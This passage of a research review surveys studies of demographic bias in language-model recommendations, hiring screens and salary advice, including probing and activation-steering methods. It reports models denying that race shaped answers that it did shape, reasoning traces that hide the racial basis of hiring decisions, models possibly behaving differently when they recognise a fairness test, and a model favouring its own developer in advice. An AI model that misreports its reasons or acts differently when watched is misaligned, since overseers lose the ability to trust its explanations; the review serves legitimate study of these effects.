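The same process can affect recommendations, as it did with the financial prompts that Choukhmane and colleagues collected. If men and women have watched different films, a model that uses only viewing history will recommend different films to them on average, and may predict one group's tastes more accurately. Detecting these differences requires comparing real groups of users.

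### Stereotyping or personalisation

When a model gives a woman a different list of recommendations, it could be stereotyping her or giving her what she wants. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) examines this question for race, using models that are now old, such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Simulated users asked which universities or neighbourhoods to consider. Some stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), some hinted at it through dialect or a reference to something that people associate with a racial group, and some gave no sign of it. The researchers then looked up what share of each recommended place's students or residents were of the user's race.

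Explicit statements of race had the largest effect, associated references had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little. When the researchers asked, the models often denied using race. The neighbourhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended to Black users averaged 12.5% Black residents when the prompt gave no sign of race, 17.1% when the model denied that race had played a part, and 36.5% when it acknowledged that race had.

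On one view, most of this is bias. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) defines fair recommendation as giving people with comparable histories similar recommendations, whatever their sensitive attributes. Kantharuban and colleagues add that a model can guess a user's race wrongly, because anyone may enjoy Japanese films or play basketball. For housing, they point to the American practice of redlining, which denied minority residents homes and services outside certain areas. A model that steers Black users towards Black neighbourhoods without being asked could help preserve the resulting segregation. Even users who want such recommendations may get a poor selection. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the cities' Black residents.

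One argument for personalisation is that a model that ignores identity has to give everyone a default list, which may suit one group better than others. Kantharuban and colleagues found that White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while other users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that reflected their background. A Black student may want to hear about historically Black universities, and leaving them out to treat everyone equally would be unhelpful.

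*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), which tests models that respond to speech, adopts a compromise in which the model uses identity only when the user asks for it. Its tests include health questions whose answers depend on biological sex and otherwise identical products sold in men's and women's versions. The rule seems a sensible default, but it requires deciding what counts as asking. "Keep in mind, I am Black" is close to a request, whereas a gender field in a stored profile is not. A test prompt can also include the request. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) had GPT-4o recommend products to a named group and explain why that group would benefit. The model associated Black consumers with hair and skin products and White consumers with headphones and smartwatches. These are recognisable stereotypes,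 but the prompt had asked for reasons that applied to the group.

Another defence of personalisation is that demographic information makes recommendations more accurate. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested this with values instead of tastes. They gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey, an international poll of social attitudes, and compared the models' answers with each person's. The profiles improved accuracy for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.584 without the profiles to 0.613 with them.

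The answers also moved towards the group's typical views. For 80.8% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to those views than the person's own answers were, compared with about 50% for answers from other people drawn from the same group. This pattern, which Zhong and colleagues call stereotyping, would be hard for any predictor to avoid if it had only group membership to go on, because the safest guess about a person would be the group's typical answer. A predictor that always gave that answer would score close to 100% on this measure. The result therefore reflects both how little a demographic profile reveals about an individual and how the models use it.

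When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments, GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32.4%. The answers were more distinctive, but their correlation with the person's own answers was 0.539 after the career conversation and 0.574 after the investment one, both lower than with no information. Three other models showed the same pattern. A conversation about investments may reveal little about someone's social values, just as a user's age and address may reveal little about the films they like.

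If a full-profile test shows that changing the label makes no difference once the model has the user's history, the dispute is settled for users with similar histories. If the label still matters, researchers can hold back some of the titles that a user later liked and check whether the label helps the model predict them. Gan and Dong held back such titles but reported accuracy only for lists made with the identity sentence, so their results do not show whether the sentence helped. It may not have helped, because when their correction moved lists away from the group's favourites, the lists usually became more likely to include something the user liked.

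Even if using gender improves predictions, users may not want a service to use it, and this matters more for a choice of university than for a choice of film. A full profile is also not a neutral record of taste. Andre and colleagues raise the possibility of a vicious circle in which a service recommends romantic films to women because women watch more of them. After a few years, a woman's viewing history may contain many romances she would not otherwise have chosen. A model could then ignore her gender, pass a label-swap test, and still recommend romances because of her history.

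## When does added context leave bias in place or increase it?

The clearest cases of a longer prompt producing a larger gap come from hiring experiments. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with prompts under which models treated Black and White candidates almost equally. When they added text about the employer, some models recommended Black candidates for interview up to 12 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumé. The added text also raised interview recommendations for women relative to men, though usually by less.

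### The same résumés with more about the employer

The researchers took 111 real résumés of information-technology workers and changed only the name and pronouns. A model acted as a screening agent, reading one résumé at a time and deciding whether to interview the person. Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another explicitly prohibited both favouring and harming historically disadvantaged groups.

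All eight models were from mid-2025 or earlier. Four were commercial (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four were open (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, and Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters). The longer prompts named Meta, General Motors or Palantir as the employer and included a description of its culture from its careers page. Some also had a "top 10%" rule to accept only candidates who would stand out among more than 200 applicants. Some asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer.

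The table shows how many percentage points more often the commercial models recommended Black candidates than White ones, averaged over the four instructions. The overall interview rate is in parentheses. For Claude, the first two rows use Sonnet 4 and the last two use 3.5 Sonnet, because Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% rule.

| Prompt | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
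| Short prompt, yes or no | 1.1 (84%) | 0.5 (80%) | 1.1 (75%) |
| Meta text, yes or no | 8.9 (68%) | 8.4 (49%) | 6.6 (59%) |
| Meta text, reasoning first | 2.4 (84%) | 0.1 (87%) | 3.8 (80%) |
| Meta text, reasoning first, top-10% rule | 7.8 (62%) | 7.4 (47%) | 4.6 (20%) |

The open models varied more. With the Meta text, Mistral's gap rose from 2.0 to 11.6 points, and Gemma 3 12B went from favouring White candidates by 0.7 points to favouring Black candidates by 10.3. The gaps for the two 27B Gemma models reached only 2.1 and 3.9 points. The short prompts also produced some bias, with GPT-4o favouring women by 3.8 points.

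The models' reasoning would not have revealed the bias to a reader. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in it, even for 63 résumés where Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's demographic group. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and described her technical skills from government work as transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

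### Why this does not contradict the other experiments

The prompts that Karvonen and Marks call simple each contained a whole résumé, so they were in effect full profiles with very little about the setting. The longer prompts kept the same profile and added details about the setting, but nothing new about the candidate. In the school-counselling experiment, by contrast, the added context included the student's grades and attendance.

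Both findings can therefore be true of the same model. Suppose a model favours one group by 15 points when given only a name, by 1 point when also given a résumé, and by 9 points when given a description of the employer as well. Karvonen and Marks did not test a name without a résumé, so their results can't show how much the résumé reduced the gap.

Their prompts also lacked a detailed job description, a limitation they acknowledge. A job description is a setting detail too, but it gives the model requirements to check the candidate against. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) audited hiring models for bias by gender and by surnames associated with Indian castes. It found little or no average bias when the models had a clear job description to match against, but warns that a lack of significant differences does not make the models neutral.

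### Results on other models

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including three that Karvonen and Marks had not used (GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and QwQ-32B), on the same résumé data. Their program proposes possible biases, edits the résumés to test each one, and keeps only those rarely mentioned in the model's reasoning. Five models had such a bias in favour of women, and five in favour of candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans, with gaps of about 3 to 5 points. All the models reasoned before answering, which had reduced the gaps in the earlier experiment.

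*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, released up to April 2026, on 24,024 pairs of applications for real job advertisements. Each prompt included the employer's name, the job title and the location. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points. Every later model either favoured Black candidates, by at most 3.0 points, or showed no clear racial gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gap by race or gender.

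The direction of the bias has therefore held up well, but the 12-point gaps have not reappeared. Neither experiment compared prompts with and without employer text, so it is unknown whether such text still widens gaps in newer models. An employer's name also provides much less context than several paragraphs about its culture.

### More candidates near the threshold

One likely reason for the wider gaps is that the longer prompts made the models more selective. The average interview rate ranged from 75% to 95% across models with the short prompts, and from 40% to 83% with the Meta text and a yes-or-no answer. A candidate whom the model would accept under any name can't contribute to a gap, so the name can affect more decisions when the model is stricter. Reasoning brought the interview rate back to at least 80% and narrowed the gaps, which also fits this explanation.

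On a rough calculation, the change in interview rates explains about half of the increase, through the ceiling effect described earlier. If race had affected the log odds of an interview as much in the short prompts as it did with the Meta text, the gap in the short prompts would have been between five and six points for Mistral, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 12B. The actual gaps were 2.0 points for Mistral, 1.1 for Claude, and 0.7 in the opposite direction for Gemma. The employer text therefore seems to have strengthened the effect of race as well.

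The results for Gemma 3 12B are another reason to doubt that selectivity is the whole explanation. With the Meta text, the model accepted 54% of candidates for interview and had a 10.3-point gap. With the General Motors text and the top-10% rule, it accepted a similar share, 59%, but the gap was about half as large, at 5.3 points.

Other experiments support the idea that demographics matter most in close decisions. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models that had to choose between equally qualified candidates picked women more often than men and Black candidates more often than White ones. When one candidate was better qualified, the models overrated candidates of different races and genders at similar rates. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch, found that many requests got a near-certain "yes" or "no" whatever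 the person's demographics, so it analysed the less clear-cut requests separately.

A model with a middling interview rate can still show only a small gap. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 46% of candidates and favoured Black candidates by only 0.7 points. A model may also have a middling average because it accepts nearly everyone for some jobs and almost nobody for others. Changing the name reversed Claude Haiku 4.5's decision in only 4% of pairs, so few candidates were close enough to the threshold for the name to matter.

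### What the employer seems to want

The models may also have inferred from the employer text that the company wanted a more diverse workforce. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) provide the most direct evidence that wording can have this effect in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They wrote 20 pairs of job advertisements with identical titles. In each pair, one version promised equal opportunity and welcomed candidates from under-represented groups, while the other emphasised polish, tradition and "cultural fit". Six small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters scored from 1 to 10 how well each job suited otherwise identical candidates.

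Black candidates averaged 8.45 and White candidates 7.16 with the inclusive wording. With the "cultural fit" wording, the averages were 6.25 and 6.16, so the gap almost disappeared. Without a neutral version, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from each wording. The inclusive advertisements also expressed the employer's preference quite openly, whereas most company descriptions only imply one.

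Karvonen and Marks tested this explanation by deleting the part of the Meta text about accessibility, engagement and people from different backgrounds. The commercial models still favoured Black and female candidates by similar amounts, so the gap did not require explicit diversity language. But the remaining text listed "Serve everyone" among the company's principles, and the name "Meta" could have its own associations.

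A company's name can affect advice in other settings. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), users asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned a possible investment. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, its developer, than when it was in OpenAI. This makes it plausible that the employer's name had an effect in the hiring experiment, but the models there were not judging their own developers. Testing this would require changing only the name and keeping the culture text the same.

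Employer text can also disadvantage women. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that women scored 0.42 points above men when job advertisements used cooperative language and 0.13 points below them when the advertisements used competitive language. The job titles differed too, but most of the change in women's scores remained when the researchers hid the titles. Adding a job advertisement to a prompt could therefore narrow, widen or reverse a gap, depending on the advertisement's wording and the original gap.

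### Whether models recognise a fairness test

A short prompt with a name, a résumé and a warning against discrimination resembles a test of bias. A model that recognises it as one might take more care to treat candidates equally, and realistic details could make the test harder to recognise. Some experiments show that models respond to the appearance of a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that wording typical of gender-bias tests made six open models more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he".

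In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for financial help. When the requests were identical apart from the names, the racial gap was $36. When the requests also described different situations, which disguised the comparison, the gap was $121. Identical requests have an obvious answer, which is to give everyone the same amount, and a model could reach it without suspecting a test. The smaller gap is therefore not clear evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test.

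Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show why the two explanations are hard to separate. The five models they tested, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, ranked four candidates at a time for jobs, loans or medical attention. The models ranked the candidates equally every time, both when the candidates differed only in name and when they had names from the same group and differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described both kinds of request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

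When the candidates' qualifications also varied, the models called the request a fairness test only 2% of the time. None of the 36 planned comparisons across rankings, ratings and yes-or-no decisions showed a significant group difference after correction, which suggests that hiding the test is not enough to bring out a strong bias. With additional hiring data, the researchers could rule out a disadvantage for Black candidates of more than 0.052 places in a four-person ranking. Names were the only race and gender cues, and the experiment ran mostly without reasoning, so other cues or settings might still produce a gap.

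Recognising a test also doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they stated that they were being tested. Karvonen and Marks did not ask their models what the prompts were for, and the longer prompts still contained the anti-bias instructions. Test recognition might explain their results, but this is conjecture.

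### When a fact about the person is also a cue

Extra information about a candidate can introduce a demographic cue. To test this, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. They paired colleges from the same regions and tried to match their academic standing.

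With the Meta text, all four open models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. The gap was 7.6 points for Mistral and Gemma 3 12B, 2.6 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.3 for Gemma 2 27B. Mistral's gap was 11.6 points when names were the cue, so the college had a smaller but still substantial effect. An employer who removed names would not have prevented this gap.

Colleges can also signal prestige, regional ties or academic specialities. To check whether race was behind the gap, the researchers edited the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They first collected activations from a separate set of prompts about Black and White people. At each layer of the model, the difference between the two averages gave a direction associated with race. They scaled this direction to a length of one and called it u. They then changed each activation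 v as follows:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages were 2 and 6, the edit would move every activation to 4 along that direction and leave the rest of each activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

With names and the Meta text, the edit reduced the average race gap to less than one point in all four open models. In the college test, the remaining gaps ranged from 1.0 points in favour of the historically Black colleges to 2.2 points against them. The prompts used to build the edit did not mention these colleges, so its success is good evidence that the models were responding largely to race. This evidence is not conclusive, because the same direction could also capture traits that the models associate with race.

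As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points and raised Gemma 3 12B's interview rate with the Meta text from 54% to 67%. The edit also doesn't explain why the employer text made race matter more.

Models do not always act on demographic cues they can detect. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models could often infer a candidate's ethnicity from a résumé without identifying details, but this had no detectable effect on screening. Most of the models shortlisted everyone, so their shortlisting rates could not differ by ethnicity. When they instead scored candidates out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points.

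### One identity attribute or several

Stating a second identity attribute can also widen a gap. In an early test of this, *CFaiRLLM* (Deldjoo and Di Noia, 2024) compared film and music recommendations for users with no stated identity, one attribute such as gender, or a combination such as gender and age. Combinations widened the disparities more than single attributes did, especially for music.

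Deldjoo and Di Noia also checked whether the recommendations matched the user's tastes. In their example, a user enjoys comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. Adding "female" to the prompt changes most of the list, but the new list still includes two films the user likes, as many as the neutral list. Adding both "teen" and "female" changes the list less, but the result includes none of the films the user likes. A comparison based only on how much the list changed would wrongly favour the second result.

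Adding a second attribute can move a score further from the neutral prompt's score without widening the gap between men and women. Suppose a female label lowers a score by 2 points, a male label leaves it unchanged, and an older-age label lowers it by 3 points for both. An older woman then scores 5 points below an unlabelled person, compared with 2 points for a woman of unstated age, but the gap between men and women is still 2 points. To show that the second attribute changes the gender gap, a researcher has to compare older women with older men.

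Kitahara and Yamaguchi had models play job seekers, each with one of four racial groups and one of two genders, and rate their interest in a job. Within each racial group, the ratings for men and women differed by no more than 0.16 points, and race and gender did not interact significantly. For the "cultural fit" advertisements, the ratings were 6.80 for Black women and 6.78 for Black men. But the models were small and rated interest as job seekers, so the result may not apply to a model acting as a recruiter or adviser.

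The effect of a second attribute probably depends on the task. Adding caste to financial prompts for GPT-4o left a large gender gap in place and introduced a gap between castes. In the ambiguous eating-disorder cases, the models' diagnoses differed sharply between white men and white women. There is no good reason to assume that a model will treat people more as individuals when the prompt states more of their identity.

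### Which kinds of context help

As a working rule, added context tends to shrink a gap when it includes a fact about the person that largely determines the answer, such as a student's grades for a question about which college to aim for, or an investor's risk tolerance for a question about how much to put into shares. Clear job requirements may have a similar effect in hiring because the model can use them to weigh the facts in a résumé, but testing this would require directly comparing prompts with and without them.

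A gap is more likely to widen when the new text turns an easy decision into a close one, suggests that the employer prefers a certain group, or adds another demographic cue. The evidence for this part of the rule is weaker because the largest increases come from models released by mid-2025, and the clearest test of employer wording used small models. Background that does none of these things, such as the neutral description of a student's time at school, may leave the gap about the same.

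For an employer, the interview rate in the test, meaning the share of candidates the model selects for interview, matters as much as the amount of context. A model that treats groups equally when it accepts 90% of candidates may not do so when it has to choose one in ten. An audit should therefore use the same job requirements, employer text and interview rate as the real hiring process.

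## When a full profile removes a gap, is the association gone or only unused?

Adding facts to a prompt does not change what a model learned in training. If a model advises men and women differently when it sees only a label, and identically when it sees a full profile, it still has the association behind the first difference. The profile can change whether the model uses that association in the conversation. With the facts available, the model may stop assuming different things about men and women, or it may keep assuming them and give both the same advice anyway. The gap in advice is zero in either case, so researchers have to look for the assumptions themselves to tell which has happened.

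### Asking the model, or reading its activations

The simplest method is to ask the model what it assumes about the user, but its answers can mislead. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations with three open models. The users never stated their demographic group, but they mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with a group. When the user then asked a question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Yet when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about a festival from their culture, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

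The alternative is a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts something about a prompt from the language model's activations. Researchers record the activations for prompts where they already know the user's group, then train the probe to tell the groups apart. A linear probe for gender has this form:

probability of "male" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on introductions that either stated the user's group or left it out. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and 7.4% of neutral ones.

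Probe scores can also mislead. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a gender probe for Llama 3.2 3B that gave a neutral message a 94% probability of coming from a man. "As a dad of three" raised this to 99.6%, and "as a mum of three" lowered it only to about 50%, though both phrases moved the score w·h + b by about 2.75. A commenter suggested that the strongly male starting point might come from the probe rather than the model, in which case the shifts are more trustworthy than the levels. The probe also rated "My husband and I" as more male than "My wife and I", so it was partly reacting to gendered words regardless of whom they described.

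A probe can also be accurate merely because the text reveals the attribute. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues) reports that chatbots contain a "user model" from which probes can read gender, age, education and social class. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined the group's published probes for Llama 2, which were 94% to 98% accurate. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation, not the activations, reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-play written to reveal the attribute, so Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out a user model. This objection is weaker when researchers train a probe on one kind of cue and test it on another, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did, because a classifier that has learned only the words "I am Asian" cannot interpret a mention of miso soup.

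Even a sound probe shows only that information is present. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, asked for emails and letters signed with a man's or a woman's name. A probe could read the name's gender from Llama 3.2 3B with 71.7% accuracy, but the name had virtually no effect on the length or complexity of the text. (Their output tests used GPT-4 unless they stated otherwise, so the two findings may come from different models.)

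Ignoring the group is a mistake in some tasks, such as predicting how demographic groups in the United States answer survey questions. Robbani (2026) gave Mistral 7B this task in *Readable, Faithful, Used*. In some of the model's internal components, groups with similar real opinions had similar representations. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their average error. Robbani also copied activations from one group's prompt into another's to see whether the answer would shift toward the first group's. The effect was clearest for combinations of race and political ideology, which the model represented relatively poorly. How well a model represents a group is therefore a weak guide to whether it uses that representation.

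### What changes inside a model when the prompt adds an occupation

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for something closer to imputation. They measured the model's estimate of the user's expertise, rather than of the user's group. A demographic label might change that estimate, and a stated occupation might correct it. They used GPT-5 to write 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations, then gave the questions to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Some prompts added only a demographic label, such as "For reference, I'm a woman." Others also gave the relevant occupation, such as "and I'm a developer."

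To compute the expertise score, they first collected activations from sentences typical of an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and a novice ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). The average for the expert sentences minus the average for the novice sentences gave a direction, e. The score is how far the activations at the end of a prompt, h, lie along that direction:

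expertise score = h · e / ‖e‖

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (6, 5) for experts and (3, 1) for novices. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A prompt with activations of (4, 2) scores (4 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 4.0, and one with (5, 2) scores 4.6. To check the measure, the researchers confirmed that adults generally scored higher than children, and users in a relevant occupation higher than users in an unrelated one.

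Adding the occupation usually raised the score. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, it also narrowed the differences between demographic groups, as one would expect if the stated occupation replaced part of what the model had been guessing. In Gemma 2 9B, it often widened them.

The visible measure was the answer's reading level, the average of two formulas that use sentence length, word length and the proportion of unfamiliar words. There were five answers to each question, or 10,000 per group. Reading level barely changed with race or gender. It differed by social class, and high-income users got more complex answers in most occupations. Stating the occupation generally reduced such differences.

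Fuentes and Mueller conclude that models can hold biases that their answers don't show. For race and gender, the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The main text describes differences in the expertise score between racial groups, but the caption to the same results reports no significant differences by race or gender. The evidence is clearer for social class, but that bias also appeared in the answers. Reading level can also miss differences in what the answers recommend. A man and a woman could receive equally complex answers even if one was advised to ask for a promotion and the other to wait.

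To test whether the representation affects behaviour, the researchers added multiples of e to the activations as the model answered, a technique called steering. Steering towards "expert" raised the reading level of the answers, and steering towards "novice" lowered it. They then used the same vector on a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task. Gemma 2 2B's hiring rate rose from 49.6% to 74.6% when they added the vector and fell to 24.8% when they subtracted it. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 95.3% to 98.9% when they added it and fell to 41.2% when they subtracted it.

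These interventions show that the direction can influence decisions, but not that a demographic label influences them through it. In the question-answering tests, the researchers added at least five times the difference between expert and novice sentences, and a label is unlikely to move the activations nearly that far. The vector also may not isolate expertise. Llama 3 8B gave slightly higher expertise scores to the candidates it rejected, and steering it with a vector for "collaboration" also changed its hiring rate. Without steering, neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly by race or gender. Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence that models use a representation, because removing the race direction from the activations nearly eliminated a gap that the models had shown without intervention.

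### A tenfold difference in assumed income

In an August 2026 follow-up to the LessWrong probes, the same blogger found that steering three small open models' representation of the user towards higher social class raised recommended salaries by 141%. Outsiders can't read the activations of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, so the blogger tested them by comparing the models' assumptions with their advice.

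In stories the models wrote about characters known only by name, José earned about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. When users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both. In another test, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several turns, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second, a difference of 2%. When asked afterwards to guess the users' incomes, it guessed $800,000 to $1 million for the first and around $85,000 for the second. Claude showed the same general pattern, and GPT-5.6 declined to give a figure.

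Recommendations for books and holidays changed more. Book requests with an emoji and exclamation marks were more likely to get romances, while blunt requests were more likely to get science fiction and thrillers. Travel advice emphasised safety and wellness for users who seemed feminine, and included more about surfing and nightlife for users who seemed masculine. The blogger reports a similar pattern for gifts and parties, and guesses that later training has left the stereotypes in place but taught models not to apply them when that would look like discrimination.

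This explanation is plausible, but the tests are informal. The only sample size in the post is 40 answers about chest symptoms, all of which recommended medical evaluation whatever the name. The blogger acknowledges that an emoji may suggest a whimsical reader rather than a woman. A few dozen answers are too few to detect a gap as small as the one Foltyn and Olsson found in investment advice.

The salary result has another possible explanation. Gemini guessed the incomes only after it had given its advice, so it may not have inferred them until it was asked. The going rate for a job also doesn't depend much on how rich the applicant is, so a model that ignores family wealth when it recommends a salary may be answering the question correctly.

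### Does an unused association matter?

One view is that it doesn't matter whether the association is gone or only unused, because users receive the model's advice and not its activations. A model needs information about which groups people associate with which jobs to write realistic fiction or recognise a sexist remark. Some associations are also accurate and useful, such as the link between sex and the risk of a particular disease. If a bank's form requires every fact relevant to an investment, and careful tests find that changing the client's gender never changes the portfolio, it is hard to identify anyone harmed by the model's unused associations about women.

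The opposing view is that the equal treatment depends on conditions that may not last. If a client leaves out a fact, the model may fill it in based on the client's demographic group, much as GPT-4o assumed that older Indian women were poorer than men. Someone may also give the model a task that its developers did not anticipate when they trained it to treat people equally.

Some evidence suggests that changing the task can change how much personas affect a model's responses. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared personas across three tasks. Assigning the model a persona made little difference to its score on a general-knowledge test. Differences between personas were more noticeable when the model graded a user's answers, and pronounced when it gave advice on salary negotiation.

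A change of cue can have the same effect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, found that GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. They then replaced the label with the user's favourite sports, added to the prompt as a stored memory, and asked GPT-5 to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one. It recommended the male one in 82.7% of cases when the prompt listed sports that people associate with men, and in 62.5% when it listed sports that people associate with women. An audit that used only the explicit label would have had almost no recommendations to compare. However, a favourite sport can reveal more about a person than their gender, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not inspect GPT-5's activations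 to check whether it was using gender or something else.

There is therefore more reason for concern about an open-ended chatbot than about a fixed form. People who write their own prompts often leave out the facts that matter most, as the financial survey by Choukhmane and colleagues found with risk.

### Removing one fact at a time

Removing a single fact from a full profile could distinguish the two views. If the model would never use the association for this kind of advice, the gap should stay at zero whichever fact is missing. If the facts only stop the model from using the association, the gap should return when the prompt omits the fact that the model would guess from the demographic label.

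*Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. The researchers had six models assess 1,388 vehicle insurance claims from a photograph and details of the car and policy, with or without the claimant's name and a written account of the accident. With everything included, no model treated men and women significantly differently. When the researchers removed the written account but kept the name, GPT-4o awarded men an average of $128 more than women. When they removed the name as well, leaving only the gender field, there was again no significant gap.

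This looks like an association coming back into use, but it is only one result from an old model. It passed Huang and colleagues' main correction for multiple tests, but its p-value of 0.0094 is above the stricter threshold of 0.00208 they used as a check. They also didn't test whether the gap was larger without the account than with it. None of the other five models, including GPT-5, had a significant gap between men and women in any version.

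A better experiment would also have to control for prompt length. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, found that adding a little uninformative context could weaken or remove the link between models' pronoun choices and gender stereotypes. Deleting a sentence might therefore bring back a gap merely because the prompt is shorter. Researchers could rule this out by replacing each deleted fact with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

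Some facts also overlap. A client who states both a low tolerance for risk and a wish to avoid any loss has given nearly the same information twice, so deleting either statement may change nothing. Researchers would therefore have to delete facts in pairs as well as one at a time. For a profile with four facts, they would need the full profile, four versions with one fact missing and six with two missing. Writing each of these for both a man and a woman makes 22 prompts.

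In an open model, researchers could also measure the assumption directly by building a score for risk tolerance, as Fuentes and Mueller did for expertise. If the full profile brings the scores for men and women together, the stated facts have replaced the assumption. If the scores stay apart while the advice is the same, the model still encodes the assumption but doesn't use it in the advice. Researchers could then copy the activations along the direction that the score measures from the man's prompt into the woman's, to test whether a difference as large as the one between the two prompts can change the advice at all.

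If the gap never returns, that would show that the model doesn't use the association for this advice, though it might still use it for another task. Risk tolerance would be the most important thing for a chatbot to ask about before recommending a portfolio if the gap returns only when the profile leaves it out.

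## Which attributes, and which ways of signalling them, drive the differences?

A demographic cue can affect advice most when two prompts differ only in that cue and contain almost nothing else. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) used prompts close to this in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* to study advice on negotiating a job offer. They deliberately gave few details about the candidate, and none about the candidate's family or preferences. The models recommended higher salaries for men and also suggested that men and women negotiate for different things.

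In the first of two experiments, the candidate stated a gender, an age of 35 or 45 and one of three occupations, such as marketing manager, and asked an open-ended question for advice. Across 6,000 queries, saying "man" instead of "woman" added $2,408 to the recommended salary (95% interval $2,097 to $2,720). Recommended salaries were higher for men at both ages in all three occupations. The second experiment signalled gender through first names and matching pronouns, in 80,000 queries to four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Male names added $5,820 on average, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

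The average gap was more than twice as large in the second experiment, which used names, as in the first, which used outright statements, but the difference can't be attributed to the cue alone. The second experiment also changed the task, asking for a target salary, a salary range and a ranking of employment terms, and its average depends heavily on Claude. Each of the four models answered 20,000 queries, so the other three must have averaged about $2,455. That is nearly the same as the gap in the first experiment, though the match may be a coincidence. Born and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the gap, which was the same in every model, than on any single average.

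Advice on what to negotiate for often differed more between women and men than one would guess from the salaries. In the open-ended answers, 80% of mentions of childcare support and 69% of mentions of parental leave came in advice to women, while 61% of mentions of stock options or other equity came in advice to men. In the second experiment, each model ranked the same 25 terms by priority. For remote or hybrid work, the odds of a higher ranking were 2.32 times as high for women as for men. They were 2.26 times as high for parental leave and 0.61 times as high for equity. If a term had a 50% chance of reaching the top half of a man's list, an odds ratio of 2.32 would give it about a 70% chance on a woman's list, and a ratio of 0.61 would give it about a 38% chance.

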